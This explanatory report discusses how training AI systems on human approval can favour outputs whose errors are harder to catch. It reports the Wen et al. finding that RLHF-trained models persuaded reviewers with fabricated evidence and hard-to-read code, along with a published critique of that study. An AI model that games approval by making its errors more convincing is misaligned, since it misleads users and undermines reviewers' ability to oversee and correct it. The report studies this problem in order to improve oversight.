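| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As predicted, training a model to imitate edits greatly reduced how much its summaries were edited when the training edits were thorough, but hardly helped when they were partial. No method was best in every setting. The experiment involved no human users and concerned style, so it doesn't show how missed factual errors affect each method. Misra and colleagues also didn't test training on the amount of editing, which was hard to implement.

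Researchers have tried keeping several trained versions of a model in use and gradually favouring whichever needs the least editing. This is sensible if less editing means a better draft, but users also edit less when they miss errors.

### When approval favours the worse system

Suppose System X is right 60% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors. System Y is right 58% of the time, but its errors are more convincing and reviewers catch only 30% of them. For simplicity, assume reviewers approve every correct output.

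| Per 1,000 outputs | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 580 |
| Wrong and caught | 240 | 126 |
| Wrong and missed | 160 | 294 |
| Approved | 760 (76%) | 874 (87%) |
| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 21% | 34% |

Training that rewards approval would favour Y, the less accurate system. Under these assumptions, the approval rate is

1 − (error rate × detection rate)

A system can therefore gain approval by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to catch. If reviewers kept catching X's errors at the current rate, X would have to cut its error rate from 40% to 21% to match Y's approval rate. Whether training makes a system more accurate or more persuasive depends partly on which is easier to learn.

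### An experiment with real reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looks for this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. Developers collect people's ratings of outputs and train a separate reward model to predict them. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly.

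In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

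The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
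|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. Harder questions can't explain why people accepted wrong outputs more often after training, because the comparison covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after. Laziness can't explain it either, since people spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

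The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so people relied more on testing them than reading them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the reviewer's first test.

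### Problems with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model had little chance of learning to answer the questions correctly. The software cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. With the general reward model, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, which is close to guessing between two options.

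Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for this setting with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passage information again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on other details of the setup as well as the missing text.

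The rerun covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. It shows that this kind of training can improve accuracy when the necessary information is available, but it did not test whether people would catch the remaining errors.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that cutting long inputs is common, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long source. But the people in their experiment had access to the passage for three minutes.

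The programming result holds up better. The software cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on programs.

The question-answering results are therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, but they show what can happen when a system's score depends on how convincing it sounds. Review can create the same conditions if people approve summaries without opening the source. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues did not open the links they received. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general risk, writing that training on feedback from users, as opposed to paid annotators, has already led production systems to mislead people.

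### Errors that stay in the labels

Missed errors also do harm when developers use corrected outputs as training examples. *HTEC* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that raising the word error rate of transcripts by one percentage point increases the error rate of a speech recogniser trained on them by about 2% in relative terms.

*Human Transcription Quality Improvement* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that training a speech recogniser on transcripts with about 6% of words wrong, instead of perfect ones, raised its error rate on clear recordings from 4.83% to 5.53%, a relative increase of 14%. At that rate, one more percentage point of transcript error would raise a recogniser's error rate from 5% to about 5.1%. Transcript errors still did harm when the researchers used a larger model and increased the training data from 1 hour to 80.

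In that experiment, people typed the transcripts from scratch, so the errors were their own. Errors that reviewers accept from a machine draft could do more harm because they follow a pattern. If a recogniser often writes "fifty" for "fifteen" and reviewers miss this half the time, it will keep learning the mistake from the corrected transcripts. Sun and colleagues found that missing words made up 42% of word errors in machine transcripts, compared with 28% in human ones. Reviewers have trouble noticing omissions, so corrected transcripts may be especially likely to lack words.

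*A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) reports that starting from a machine transcript can halve the work with similar quality, but warns that inexperienced or careless transcribers may miss some of the machine's mistakes. The project made reference transcripts by comparing several people's versions and listening again wherever they differed. This method can catch a mistake made by one person, but not one that everyone left in from the same machine draft.

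### Why silence is weak evidence

A user who does nothing after an output may be satisfied, have missed an error, or have given up. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), people said it was hard to explain why a response was wrong, and one said they did not often give feedback to AI. Some users started again instead of telling the system what to change.

Suppose 20% of outputs are wrong, and users object to 15% of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones. An objection then raises the chance that the output is wrong from 20% to 79%, while silence lowers it only to 18%. A developer who counted every output without an objection as a success would label 170 of every 1,000 outputs as right when they are wrong.

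*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train a model on users' replies to its answers. In its example, a user demands a yes or no answer on whether water is wet, and complains when the model replies "YES, water is wet". The method shows the model this complaint and recalculates how likely it would be to write each word of its first answer. Training then encourages the words whose probability rose and discourages those whose probability fell. The method can use complaints that don't state the correction, but it can't reveal errors the user didn't notice.

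Objections also need careful interpretation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) treats such feedback as a noisy training signal and considers poorly written prompts and the model's refusals as other possible causes of complaints. Users' actions may be more informative than their words, because a user can politely thank a shopping assistant and then buy nothing. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests using such behaviour, including later events such as a returned item or a cancelled booking. These events can expose errors that the user couldn't see at the time, but only after a delay.

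### Weighting approvals by detection

An approval should count for more when the reviewer would probably have caught an error. In the example, an approved output from System X has a 79% chance of being right, compared with 66% for System Y. If the developer sets the reward for each approval equal to that chance and gives nothing for a rejection, the average reward per output is 0.60 for X and 0.58 for Y. These are their true accuracies, so training would no longer favour Y.

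The team has to measure the detection rate separately for each system, for example with planted errors. It can then estimate each system's error rate by dividing the share of rejected outputs by the detection rate, which gives 24% / 0.6 = 40% for X and 12.6% / 0.3 = 42% for Y. If it assumed a detection rate of 45% for both, it would get 53% for X and 28% for Y, and would still wrongly prefer Y.

With 100 planted errors per system, uncertainty about the detection rate alone puts X's error rate between about 35% and 48%, and Y's between about 32% and 58%. A test of that size couldn't rank the two systems, but it would show that Y's extra approvals are poor evidence of accuracy. The team would also have to repeat the test as training continues, because training can make errors harder to catch.

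The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Based on its results with a small model that learns from users, *Learning through Discernment* recommends trusting a verdict only when the user can check the result and ignoring unclear reactions, so feedback gets either full weight or none. Gao and colleagues tested a finer weighting on transcripts. Five people transcribed each recording, and software chose each word according to how many of them had written it and how confident a model was in it. The error rate was 4.9%, compared with 8.5% for a transcript picked at random.

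### Checking a sample more carefully

A team can also pay for a thorough check of some outputs before using them for training. Gao and colleagues did this before combining their transcripts. Software picked out the 5.4% of submissions that looked worst and sent them to another worker, which reduced the average error rate from 10.9% to 8.5%. Some of the rejected transcripts were empty or incomplete, so they were easier to identify than errors in fluent text would be.

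On one part of the data, the two steps together cut the transcript error rate from 6% to 3%, and the recogniser's error rate on clear recordings fell from 5.53% to 5.07%. Perfect transcripts would have brought it to 4.83%, so the cleaning removed about two thirds of the extra errors caused by transcript mistakes.

Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, studied which chatbot answers to send to an expensive editor, such as an expert or a stronger model. They prove that, if the probabilities are known, the best policy sends an answer when

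*p* > *α* + *β* × *c*

where *p* is the chance that the editor would change the answer and *c* is the cost of checking it. *α* sets how selective the policy is, and *β* rises when the budget is tight. With *α* at 0.1 and *β* at 0.03 per minute, a two-minute check is worthwhile if the chance of an edit exceeds 16%, while a ten-minute check needs a chance above 40%.

In practice, the system has to estimate *p* from the editor's earlier decisions. Mirrokni and colleagues tested a small model that did this on four sets of maths, science and factual questions, where the editor could check at most half of the answers. It generally left fewer errors unchecked than a large language model asked to choose which answers the editor should check. They used answer keys in place of real editing and did not train a model on the corrections, so they have not shown that the method produces better systems.

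The method also learns only from the answers it sends to the editor, so the team should check some outputs at random, as with routing by confidence. In the earlier example, an expert who checked 200 approved outputs from each system would expect to find about 42 errors in X's outputs and 67 in Y's.

### Rewarding outputs that are easier to check

Suppose a third system, Z, is right 58% of the time, like Y, but its errors are so easy to see that reviewers catch 80% of them. Only 84 errors per 1,000 outputs get past review, compared with 160 for X and 294 for Y. Yet Z has the lowest approval rate, at 66%, so training on approval would rank it last. However, reviewers have to repair 336 of its outputs per 1,000, compared with 240 for X.

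The closest evidence on how to train such a system comes from an additional experiment by Wen and colleagues, which rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Accuracy increased, and people's rate of accepting wrong outputs rose much less than when the reward imitated human judgment. People's confidence in their judgments of the programs was also better calibrated. But the training did not improve the explanations that came with the answers, and people often said they were unsure. Rewarding accuracy can therefore remove the incentive to mislead, but the answers may still be hard to check.

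A developer could add a separate reward for features that help reviewers, such as exact quotations or short program functions that a person can test one at a time. In the rerun of the question-answering experiment, software marked quotations that matched the story exactly, and the reward model was instructed not to trust the others. Accuracy rose, but too many other things had changed to attribute the gain to the quotation check. An exact match also shows only that the words are in the source, not that they support the answer. Wen and colleagues found that models sometimes defended wrong answers with real fragments of the passage.
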